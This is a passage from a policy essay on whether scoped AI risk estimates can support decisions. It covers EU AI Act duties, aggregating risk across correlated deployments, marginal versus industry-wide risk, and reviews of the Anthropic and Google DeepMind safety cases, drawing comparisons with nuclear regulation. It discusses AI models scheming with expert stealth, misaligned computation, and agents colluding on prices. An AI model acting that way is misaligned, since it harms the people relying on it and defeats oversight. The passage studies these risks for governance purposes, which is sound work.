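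Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the provider of a system classed as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess the risks of both the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose is the use, including the conditions of use, that the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that goes against that purpose but could be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from contact with other systems.

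Because providers must consider misuse, they can't shrink the scope of a risk estimate just by writing a narrow label. NHTSA found that "foreseeable misuse" of Autopilot had led to avoidable crashes. By that standard, the estimate should include drivers who stop watching the road.

The Act also covers later changes. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the legal requirements or alters its intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to anyone who gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

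If the personnel department starts using the firm's staff assistant to rank job applicants, the firm probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it as one, even though nobody has connected a tool or retrained the model. This division of work seems sensible because the firm knows about the new use and the developer may not. The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply the information the firm needs.

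The original provider has no duty to help if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid the duty by ruling out such uses in its terms, and the firm that repurposed the system would then have to assess a model it knows very little about. The rule also relies on the firm realising that it has changed the purpose. A manager who pastes in a few CVs is unlikely to think of this as becoming a provider under European law. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model to commit a crime won't file an assessment.

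These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July, reported by the National Law Review, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

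## Adding separate estimates together

European law leaves the assessment of each high-risk system to its provider. If every developer and customer in the world did the same for every use of AI, and did it well, another estimate would cover whatever one scoped estimate left out. A supporter of scoped estimates could then rely on the part of the fourth premise that lets an estimate leave out a risk if somebody assesses it separately. Adding all the estimates together might even give the overall figure that Collman and colleagues want from developers.

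### Five hundred small risks

Imagine that 500 deployment classes cover every use of AI without overlapping, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{500}\approx 4.9\%$$

So 500 estimates that each look reassuring can add up to about a 1 in 20 chance every year.

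Now suppose that all the risk comes from one flaw in a model that every class uses, and that the flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing trouble in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then only 1 in 10,000, but if it happens, all 500 classes fail at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, because averages add up whether or not the failures are connected:

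$$500\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=0.05\text{ a year}$$

The table also includes a mixed case, in which a tenth of each class's risk comes from the shared flaw and the rest from causes specific to that class. Nuclear engineers often model common-cause failures this way.

| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
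| Chance of at least one | 4.9% | 4.4% | 0.01% |
| Chance of five or more | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The chance of at least one failure is nearly the same whether failures are independent or follow the mixed case, but five or more failures in the same year are about 4,000 times as likely in the mixed case.

Which case is worse depends on how much harm a single failure does. If each failure is a regional disaster, 500 at once could do far more than 500 times the harm of one, since regions couldn't help each other. If a single failure would end civilisation, the other 499 make no difference, so it would be much better for all the risk to come from one shared flaw.

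A regulator who has all 500 figures but doesn't know how the failures are connected can say only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 0.01%, the risk for each class, and 5%, the sum across all classes. The upper figure is about 500 times the lower one, a wider gap than the one between the worried and sceptical forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study.

Even the 5% is a safe upper limit only if the individual estimates are right. If assessors make unrelated mistakes, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel. But if they all rely on the same test, which understates the risk tenfold, every estimate will be too low. The chance of at least one catastrophe, assuming independent failures, would then be 39%.

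### Why classes fail together

Two classes that use the same model share the errors it has learned. One update can reach every customer on the same day, and a filter that misses something in one product will probably miss it in others. Someone who finds a way around the safeguards in one product can try it in the others within hours. A model with aims its developers didn't intend might pursue them in every class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes widespread use of a single model across critical services as a monoculture. The flood at Fukushima showed that several reactors can fail together when they depend on equipment in the same basements.

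Sharing a model doesn't make failures perfectly correlated, though. In Lee and colleagues' chemistry experiment, GPT-5.2 gave far more harmful answers in some harnesses than in others, so a weakness that does damage in one class may do almost none in another. Failures across classes built on one model are probably partly correlated, but nobody has the data to say how strongly.

Insurers have a commercial reason to study whether one cause could produce losses for many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls this "accumulation risk" and describes it as the most uncertain part of pricing insurance for AI agents, and the part where insurers' usual methods help least. For now, it rates the risk as low or manageable through exclusions, because most deployments are narrow and the market is young. It predicts that this will change quickly as more firms come to depend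 on a few model providers.

An exclusion is itself a way of narrowing scope. The insurer no longer has to estimate the loss, but the customer still bears it.

### Adding up the causes

Adding risk estimates together is difficult even within one company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from four threat models, two as "very low but not negligible", one as "very low" and one as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work so far passed a societal cost-benefit test because the risk was low for each. This overall assessment takes up less than one page of a report of about 100 pages.

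Nobody can add words. If "low" means anything below 1%, four low risks could come to almost 4%.

The size of one of the four risks can also depend on another. Anthropic worries about sabotage by AI models largely because it could make some other catastrophe more likely, and gives a 50% increase as an example. That increase would add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that had a 2% chance of happening, but only a tenth of a point if the chance were 0.2%. So nobody can estimate the risk from sabotage without first estimating the risk of the catastrophe.

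By August, Anthropic was defining its misalignment risk as the total expected harm, after safeguards, from every misaligned computation by its models. It divided this into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that shows up in many situations, and from unknown misalignment that shows up only in particular ones. thezvi accepts that this is true by definition but doesn't know how anyone could calculate the sum or use it. The division is somewhat useful because it covers every misaligned computation, but it doesn't provide estimates of the harm in each category.

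Different kinds of harm may not have a common unit. Cyber attacks mostly cost money, weapons kill people, and manipulation can erode trust. Ziosi and colleagues report that it is unclear how developers should combine separate judgements into one about the whole system, or whether a single unacceptable risk should rule the system out. Some established standards accept an increase in one risk if other risks fall by at least as much, but applying that rule requires a way to compare the two changes.

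*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* measures the extra harm from each kind of AI-assisted cyber attack in dollars, a common unit that lets it add the results. Because these are averages, adding them is valid even if different kinds of attack tend to happen together. But many of the inputs are the paper's own illustrative guesses, and it found too little evidence to set a numerical limit for biological weapons.

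### Harms that need more than one agent

Some harms would not appear in any of the 500 estimates because no single class causes them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides these harms by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same aim can fail to coordinate, agents with opposing aims can enter damaging conflicts, and agents that are supposed to compete can collude.

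Some of the best evidence about collusion comes from much simpler software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing programs became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose when both adopted such a program but not when only one did. Testing either program against a human competitor might have revealed no problem. Assad and colleagues had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, so the result is less certain than a direct comparison would be.

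*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists tacit collusion among other systemic risks, including herding, where many agents move in the same direction, and strong coupling, which can let trouble in one system spread to others. The paper warns that making each system safe is not enough to make the whole safe.

Assessors can也 evaluate interacting agents together. For example, they could put the firm's payment agent and a supplier's invoicing agent in one larger class, which would then cover a loss that needs both. This works well for two agents whose owners know about each other. But 500 classes contain 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. Most of these never interact, so assessors could skip them, but they would need to know which ones do. The firm can list its suppliers, but it may not know which of them use agents, and an agent that searches the open internet may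 deal with others that nobody expected.

Society already manages interactions between people and companies without assessing every combination. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, whichever traders caused the fall. A rule like this can limit the harm from interactions that no one predicted. Similarly, some of the most useful safety measures for AI may not belong to any deployment class.

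### Slow harm from acceptable uses

Other harms might come from a very large number of uses that each seem fine. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, points out that the economy and the state have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and this gives ordinary people some influence over both. If AI takes over most of the work, institutions will need people less and may become less responsive to them. The changes could also reinforce each other. A company that no longer depends on its workers might use its profits to lobby for laws that make it easier to replace the workers who remain. People could lose most of their influence this way even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

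The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which come from one overwhelming event, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual users. It argues that harm can build up through the repetition and order of a person's exchanges with AI, or through feedback between those exchanges, even when every answer is acceptable. For example, a chatbot might tell an anxious person that a symptom is probably harmless. This may be good advice once. But if the person asks forty times over several months and never sees a doctor, the same answer may do serious harm, even though a test that graded each answer separately would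 pass all forty.

Most of the evidence for these arguments is by analogy. Countries that live on oil revenue rather than taxes often have less accountable governments, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' account, though there are exceptions such as Norway. The lesson from social media is also uncertain. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* acknowledges that the link between media use and well-being varies a lot from person to person.

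The main objection to the argument about lost influence is that gradual change gives people time to respond. Machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries, and ordinary people there gained political power over the same period. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that those workers moved into other jobs where somebody still needed them, while sufficiently capable AI might leave few such jobs. So the disagreement is largely about how much work AI will eventually take over, which depends on all the classes of deployments together.

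Assessors may also exclude these harms on purpose. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest that a limit on risk could cover only the direct effects of developing or using a model. The limit would then cover harm by a criminal who uses the model but not harm to workers it displaces. Such a rule may be necessary to make the limit workable, but if every assessor follows it, all 500 estimates will omit the slow harms.

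### Dividing a limit instead of adding up risks

A regulator could also start with the total risk that society will accept and give each class a share of it. If the total is 1 in 10,000 a year and 500 classes get equal shares, each share is 1 in 5 million a year.

Koessler and colleagues explain that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. American rules for rocket launches, for example, used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 a single limit of 100 in a million replaced all three. The permitted total rose only slightly, but a launch company could now offset a higher risk from debris with a lower one from gas.

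The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures in aircraft also comes from dividing a total. According to the regulators' guidance, there was historically about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of one in 10 million per flight hour for all the systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a number the guidance describes as arbitrary, and gave each an equal share of that limit.

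Nuclear regulators often set limits for each reactor instead. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limits as 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in a million a year for a large release of radiation. If each of the country's roughly 95 reactors were at the first limit, the chance of core damage somewhere would be almost 1% a year. Building another 95 at the same limit would nearly double that chance. The regulator can at least keep track of the total because it licenses every reactor. No one licenses AI deployments like this, and a company can create a new class of deployment in an afternoon by connecting a model to another tool.

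Several proposals for AI divide up the risk from one developer or system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats the risk a developer will tolerate as a budget, so a developer that wants its model to be good at coding might allocate more of it to the risk of cyber attacks. Banerjee and Raju divide the budget for a single system among its data, hardware and models. These methods don't determine how much of society's total risk budget each developer should get. Equal shares would encourage a company to split itself in two, while shares based on use would reward whoever grew fastest.

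In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts in Oxford that discussed this problem. They note that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, although most discussion is about how each company manages its own. It is currently hard to tell how much each system contributes to that risk. They want companies to use more standardised methods so that governments can combine the results, and they think the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable.

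Dividing the limit has another cost, because it removes much of the advantage that small classes seemed to have in testing. The system in the earlier example, with 10 million calls a year and a limit of 1 in 1,000, needed about 30 billion clean test calls. Suppose the developer splits this use evenly into 500 classes. Each now handles 20,000 calls and is allowed a risk of 1 in 500,000, so the permitted risk per call is

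$$\frac{1}{500{,}000}\times\frac{1}{20{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

This is the same as before, so each of the 500 classes needs its own 30 billion clean calls. A small class needs less testing only if it is allowed to use up the whole limit by itself. The developer could count the same test calls towards several classes only by assuming that the model behaves the same way in all of them. If that is true, the model may also fail the same way in all of them.

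### What one developer adds, and what everybody adds

In its February report, Anthropic says it considers each risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Industry-wide risk, which it also calls "absolute", is the level of risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

A small example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a group will attempt a devastating attack, and that it can succeed only with help from an AI model. Five developers offer suitable models. Each one's safeguards have a 50% chance of failing against the group, independently of the others, and the group needs only one of them to fail. The chance of a successful attack is

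$$10\%\times\left(1-0.5^5\right)\approx 9.7\%$$

If one developer withdrew its model, the chance would still be about 9.4%, because the group could try the other four. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that it adds only about 0.3 percentage points. The five marginal risks sum to 1.6 points, even though removing all five models would reduce the risk to zero.

Adding marginal risks can also overstate the total when a harm requires two systems together. If a payment agent and an invoicing agent can cause a loss only in combination, removing either would prevent it. Each agent's marginal risk is then the whole loss, and adding them counts it twice.

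Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why the company considers what other developers do. Before February 2026, its policy was to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic now thinks that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The example above supports part of this reasoning. The risk of an attack would fall only from 9.7% to 9.4% if one developer cut its chance of failure from 50% to 10%, but to 4.1% if all five did.

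But each of the five can reason the same way. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could end up behaving recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to. They also point out that nobody has settled on the baseline for a marginal estimate. It could be a world without AI, a world with competitors' current models, or one that also includes the company's own older models. Including those older models in the baseline would let small increases in risk build up, as Wallace and colleagues warned could happen with open-weight releases.

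Anthropic has adopted some rules to limit this. It promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it thinks the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it has to describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that small share is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that assessing both kinds of risk lets the company signal that it finds the industry's overall risk unacceptable.

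Still, neither of Anthropic's figures is the actual total. Its industry-wide figure describes an imaginary industry in which every developer is like Anthropic. The real risk could be higher if other developers are less careful, or lower if their models are less capable. Estimating it would require comparable information from every developer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common minimum standards and a shared way to measure whether companies meet them. It cites a similar concern from Google DeepMind, which says its own framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

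### What an incomplete sum can do

Supporters of scoped estimates can reply that even an incomplete sum is useful because it gives a floor for the total. If assessors have studied only 50 of the 500 classes, the expected harm from all 500 can't be lower than the expected harm from those 50. However, people may also want to subtract the harm that AI prevents, for example by finding weaknesses in software before criminals do.

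However, assessors need a minimum for each class to calculate a floor, and safety arguments usually provide a maximum. If 50 developers each show that their risk is at most 1 in 10,000, all 50 risks could still be zero. Adding the maximums for a tenth of the classes gives neither a floor nor a ceiling for the total risk. The firm can establish a minimum for wrong payments because it has records of them, but there are few such records for catastrophes.

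An incomplete sum can also help a safety team set priorities. If three of the 50 classes account for 90% of the known harm, halving the risk in those three would remove 45% of it, while shutting down the other 47 would remove only 10%. The team can act on this without knowing the total, as long as it remembers that people may have assessed these 50 classes first because they were the easiest to measure.

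A regulator with a fixed limit can refuse approval based on a floor alone. If the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and one class has at least a 1 in 500 chance, the total is over the limit regardless of the risk from the other 499. But if the floor for the 50 studied classes is 1 in 5,000, the regulator can't approve yet, because it still needs a ceiling for those 50 and for the 450 that nobody has studied.

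## What a scoped estimate needs before a decision can rest on it

If developers choose which deployment classes to assess, the ones they study may not be typical of the rest. Whoever writes a scoped estimate usually also chooses its scope, and can pick one where evidence is easy to collect or the results already look good. This is probably the most serious remaining objection to scoped estimates, because the choice of scope can mislead even when every number in the estimate is right.

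Suppose the manager in charge of the payment agent tries it on twenty kinds of invoice, with 300,000 calls for each. In every kind, the true failure rate is just over 1 in 100,000, so each has about a 5% chance of a clean run by luck. The chance that at least one of the twenty comes out clean is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

If she then limits the class to that kind of invoice, she will report a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, and nothing in the report will look wrong. She may believe that she has found what the agent is good at. She could check by testing the agent again on new invoices of that kind. Or she could require about 600,000 clean calls for each kind from the start, which would keep the overall chance of a lucky result to 5%.

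Anthropic focused its 2025 pilot report on its own offices because it expected the most risk there, so developers don't always pick the easy setting. But there is some evidence that convenience and outside pressure affect what companies cover.

### What company frameworks leave out

Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published by Future of Being Human, compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He calls a risk an "orphan" if it matters to society but gets little attention in the companies' own safety systems.

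Maynard's main example is persuasion. In December 2023 OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked four dangers, including AI that changes people's beliefs, and graded each from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document OpenAI wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Regulators had begun to influence the list of risks by then, and Maynard sees little evidence that the danger itself had suddenly grown.

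He suggests that a company tends to keep a risk in its own framework if the risk is measurable, auditable and severe enough, and if addressing it doesn't put the company at too great a disadvantage to its competitors.

The dates fit Maynard's account of why manipulation came back, but they don't show that OpenAI dropped persuasion to make itself look safer. The 2025 framework covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company can reasonably keep a separate framework for catastrophes. But leaving persuasion out meant that it no longer had published thresholds or a public record of how OpenAI's commitments changed. Maynard's paper is a preprint that began as a draft by Claude Fable 5, which is made by one of the companies the paper compares, though he says he spent three days rewriting it himself.

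SaferAI researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they didn't already know about, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. These weaknesses make each other worse, because a company that doesn't look beyond its list of known risks won't find what is missing, and without a stated tolerance it can't tell whether a known omission is large.

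A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall, so companies could already have written much better frameworks. Still, the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores may be natural in a young field. The scores also measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they did. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published new frameworks.

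### A survey of sixteen employees

Outside reviewers can challenge a developer's choice of scope, but how much they find depends on what they can see.

METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, where Anthropic claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR had good access. From March, it could read non-public material, including the questions from a staff survey, and discuss it with Anthropic employees in a shared chat channel. It rated the main claims on how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported them and whether METR agreed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed the review to appear uncut.

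METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version of METR's review, describes the survey's crucial question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million, so even a unanimous result couldn't establish that the risk was very low.

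Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its staff hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a high risk, the process would not have caught anyone who misunderstood the question and gave too low an answer.

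Anthropic's conclusion was also broader than its argument. Anthropic claimed the risk was very low for research in any field, but mostly considered AI research, which it treated as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR also pointed out that research could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

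METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. A decision-maker with only Anthropic's report could not have known that its conclusion was sound.

### What "internal deployment" meant at Google DeepMind

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming had much less access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six people each worked about one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on public information.

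Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests showed the model did not have both. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks an argument into claims and evidence and searches for "defeaters", reasons why a step might fail. They also worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and built three arguments against relying on Google DeepMind's argument.

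The reviewers had trouble establishing what Google DeepMind's case covered. It applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those responsible for Android, Chrome and Search. The company did not specify whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or how long the case would remain valid. It also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion.

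The tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. They cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, which involved no concealment. Their other main example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty code. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, which shows that critics can be as loose about scope as developers.

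The review may be harsher than the safety case deserved. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe. They also praised the case as unusually explicit, and could find these gaps only because the company had published it.

Greater access let METR find a miscounted survey answer that no one could have found from outside. But in both reviews, the developer decided which argument outsiders would examine. Someone else could make that choice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, though thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

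### How reactor regulators deal with an incomplete model

American nuclear regulators have faced the same problem for decades. Suppose a power company wants permission to take a cooling system out of service for seven days at a time instead of three, for maintenance while the reactor is running. It submits an estimate of how much this would increase the risk, but its model of the plant may leave out fires or earthquakes.

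*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, describes three ways to deal with such a gap. The company can extend the model to include the missing hazard, show that the hazard is too small to affect the decision, or narrow its request so that the hazard doesn't matter.

The company can't always choose the easiest of these options. If the missing hazard could change the decision and the NRC has endorsed a standard for modelling it, the company has to build a proper model or narrow its request. It can submit a rougher, cautious estimate only if no such standard exists.

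Analysts often use a bounding analysis to show that a hazard left out of an estimate is small. This combines the worst credible outcome with an upper limit on how often it could happen. For example, they might assume that any fire in a room destroys everything and that nobody puts it out. If the risk is negligible even then, they don't need a detailed fire model. They can also rule out some hazards without calculation, such as an avalanche in the middle of a desert. When they rule out part of an existing plant, they have to walk through it to check that the layout is what they think it is.

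A bounding analysis has to cover the whole range of possibilities. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an analysis of broken pipes between 8 and 24 inches wide. That analysis isn't a bound if a smaller or larger break could be worse.

A rule also prevents analysts from omitting a large risk by splitting it into small pieces. Each accident sequence they leave out should contribute less than 1% of the estimated risk from its hazard, and all the omitted sequences together should contribute less than 5%. Ten sequences that contribute 0.9% each would meet the first limit but total 9%, so the analysts would have to apply a stricter limit to each.

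The company might instead narrow its request by designing the change so that it doesn't affect any equipment that protects against fires. Nobody then needs to know how large the fire risk is, because the change doesn't alter it.

These methods work only for gaps that somebody has noticed. For unnoticed gaps, the NRC relies on safety margins and several layers of protection. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) allows a change to increase risk only slightly, partly because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry. The NRC also expects the company to monitor the effects of the change, and the company bears the burden of justifying its method.

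### Which of these options AI developers have

AI developers can extend their risk models, but it's hard to say when the models cover enough. SaferAI's nine models of cyber attacks covered more than a single model would have, but their results were still too uncertain to guide a decision. AI has no settled equivalent of the NRC's modelling standards, so a developer and a critic can disagree indefinitely about whether a model of sabotage is complete enough.

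A bounding analysis works well where something caps the harm. For example, the firm forgot its outside bookkeeper when it estimated losses from the payment agent. If the agent's account never holds more than $50,000 and the firm refills it at most once a month, her use of the agent can't lose the firm more than $600,000 a year through that account. The true figure is probably far lower, but if the firm could survive a loss of $600,000, it can decide whether to keep the agent without studying her invoices.

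OpenAI attempted a bounding analysis for biology and hacking when it tested its open-weight model gpt-oss. Like the analysis of medium-sized pipes, it put no limit on harms outside its range, such as political manipulation. When the worst credible outcome is a catastrophe, the developer also has to put an upper bound on its probability, which brings back the problem of the 30 billion test calls.

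Narrowing the decision is usually the easiest option. If the firm's tests contained no foreign invoices, it can let the agent pay domestic suppliers and leave foreign ones to its clerks. This works only if the decision leaves the omitted risk unchanged. If the firm dismisses half its clerks because the agent now handles domestic invoices, those who remain may make more mistakes with the foreign ones. For the same reason, a developer that releases a model to the public can rarely claim that its decision doesn't affect the uses its estimate left out.

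The nuclear system also relies on the company having to ask someone else for permission. An AI developer that approves its own release can choose the most convenient option.

### Six conditions

The failures in these reviews and in earlier cases suggest six conditions that a scoped estimate should meet before anyone bases a decision on it:

| Condition | A failure that it addresses |
|---|---|
| People can observe whether a use is inside the boundary | "Internal deployment" at Google could mean a few teams or 185,000 people |
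| The developer fixes the boundary before seeing the results | Anthropic followed up survey answers that implied a high risk, but not the others |
| Something enforces the boundary | Tesla told drivers to pay attention, and many didn't |
| Someone will notice if the system leaves the class, and has to respond | TEPCO calculated that a larger tsunami was possible and took no interim precautions |
| The estimate states what it leaves out | Readers of the 1975 reactor study's summary had little chance of learning what was missing |
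| The decision is no wider than the class | The same study extended results from two reactors to 98 others |

The firm could make its boundary observable by replacing "text-only" with "the assistant's account has no credentials for any system that can send money". Two people who check this independently should get the same answer. Google DeepMind could similarly have listed the teams, tools and permissions that its case covered.

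A developer may learn something during testing that justifies changing a boundary it fixed in advance, but it should then publish both versions, explain the change and run new tests. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or just weakens the framework. A date on a document is still weak protection, because a developer can run private tests before writing it. Having someone else choose the test data would help.

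Noticing that a system has left its class is useful only if somebody has to act. A plan to "reassess if circumstances change" doesn't specify who reassesses or whether the system keeps running in the meantime. The firm could instead set the network to block any new connection to the payment system and allow only the head of IT to unblock it.

The monitored quantity also has to change fast enough to be useful. If the firm expects 100 wrong payments a year, it should see about eight a month, and a doubling would probably become obvious within a month or two. Catastrophes are too rare to count this way, so the developer has to monitor the safeguards instead.

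Anyone listing the risks that an estimate leaves out should also state who, if anyone, is assessing each one. OpenAI partly did this for persuasion in its 2025 framework by referring readers to its usage policies, but readers also needed to know that those policies had no thresholds for persuasion. No list can include a risk that nobody has thought of, so the decision-maker should also leave a margin. For example, a firm that can afford to lose $100,000 a year might approve the agent only if the estimate is below $50,000. The factor of two is somewhat arbitrary, but it matches Lewis and colleagues' standard for a significant omission.

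Finally, whoever approves the system should copy the boundary from the estimate into the approval. Otherwise an estimate for domestic invoices can turn into permission to "use the agent for payments" by the time it reaches the finance department.

### Recording assumptions and testing them

These conditions depend on assumptions that can stop being true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers describe the system and its surroundings to reviewers, say how long the argument remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it, and identify the parts they consider weakest. These details are particularly important for a case based on what a model can't do, because the developer is usually working to make its next model more capable.

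A complete list of assumptions would be too long to monitor. Drouin and colleagues suggest concentrating on the "key" ones, where a credible alternative would change the decision. Take the text-only assistant again. Its total risk came to about 51 in a million, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that some team connects it to the payment system. Suppose the firm will accept up to 100 in a million:

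| Change in assumptions | Total risk, per million | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | Yes |
| The text-only assistant is ten times as risky | 60 | Yes |
| The chance of a connection is 10% instead of 5% | 101 | No |

The firm's estimate for the assistant could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the decision, but an error of a factor of two in its estimate for the connection could change it. So the firm should spend its effort on the connection, even though testing the assistant may be more interesting. It could keep a short register listing the owner, test and next test date for each key assumption.

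People need to repeat these tests because an assumption can be true when someone writes it down and false a month later. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a barrier that protects a reactor from objects thrown by a tornado. An analysis may rule out tornado damage because of the barrier, but that conclusion no longer holds if workers move the barrier for maintenance. The setting that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for its contractors similarly removed a protection that an estimate might have assumed was in place.

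A replacement safeguard needs its own test. If a plant removes a fire barrier, it may post someone to watch for fires. This can work against a fire that grows slowly, but not against a sudden electrical explosion. Similarly, a weekly review of an agent's tools can't stop a single large payment.

### Taxis, internal agents and published weights

The six conditions are much easier to meet for some systems than for others:

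| Condition | Driverless taxi service | Company's internal AI agents | Openly released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable boundary | Yes: streets, speeds and weather | Mostly: accounts and tools, but less so tasks | Only for the original weights |
| Fixed before results | Yes, if the company also names its benchmark first | Possible, but outsiders may be unable to check | Possible before release |
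| Enforced | Yes, by the cars and the company | Partly | No |
| Exit noticed, with a response | Yes: the company can stop the cars | Partly | Usually not, and nobody can recall every copy |
| Omissions stated | Possible | Possible | Possible, but the list is very long |
| Decision no wider than the class | Yes, if the company gets approval area by area | Yes, if approval covers internal use only | Only if the class includes every later use |

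A taxi service like Waymo's can meet all six for injuries. It would still have to state that its record doesn't yet show much about deaths or about a fault that affects every car at once. To expand to a city with heavy snow, it would need a new estimate, because that city would fall outside the class of deployments it had studied.

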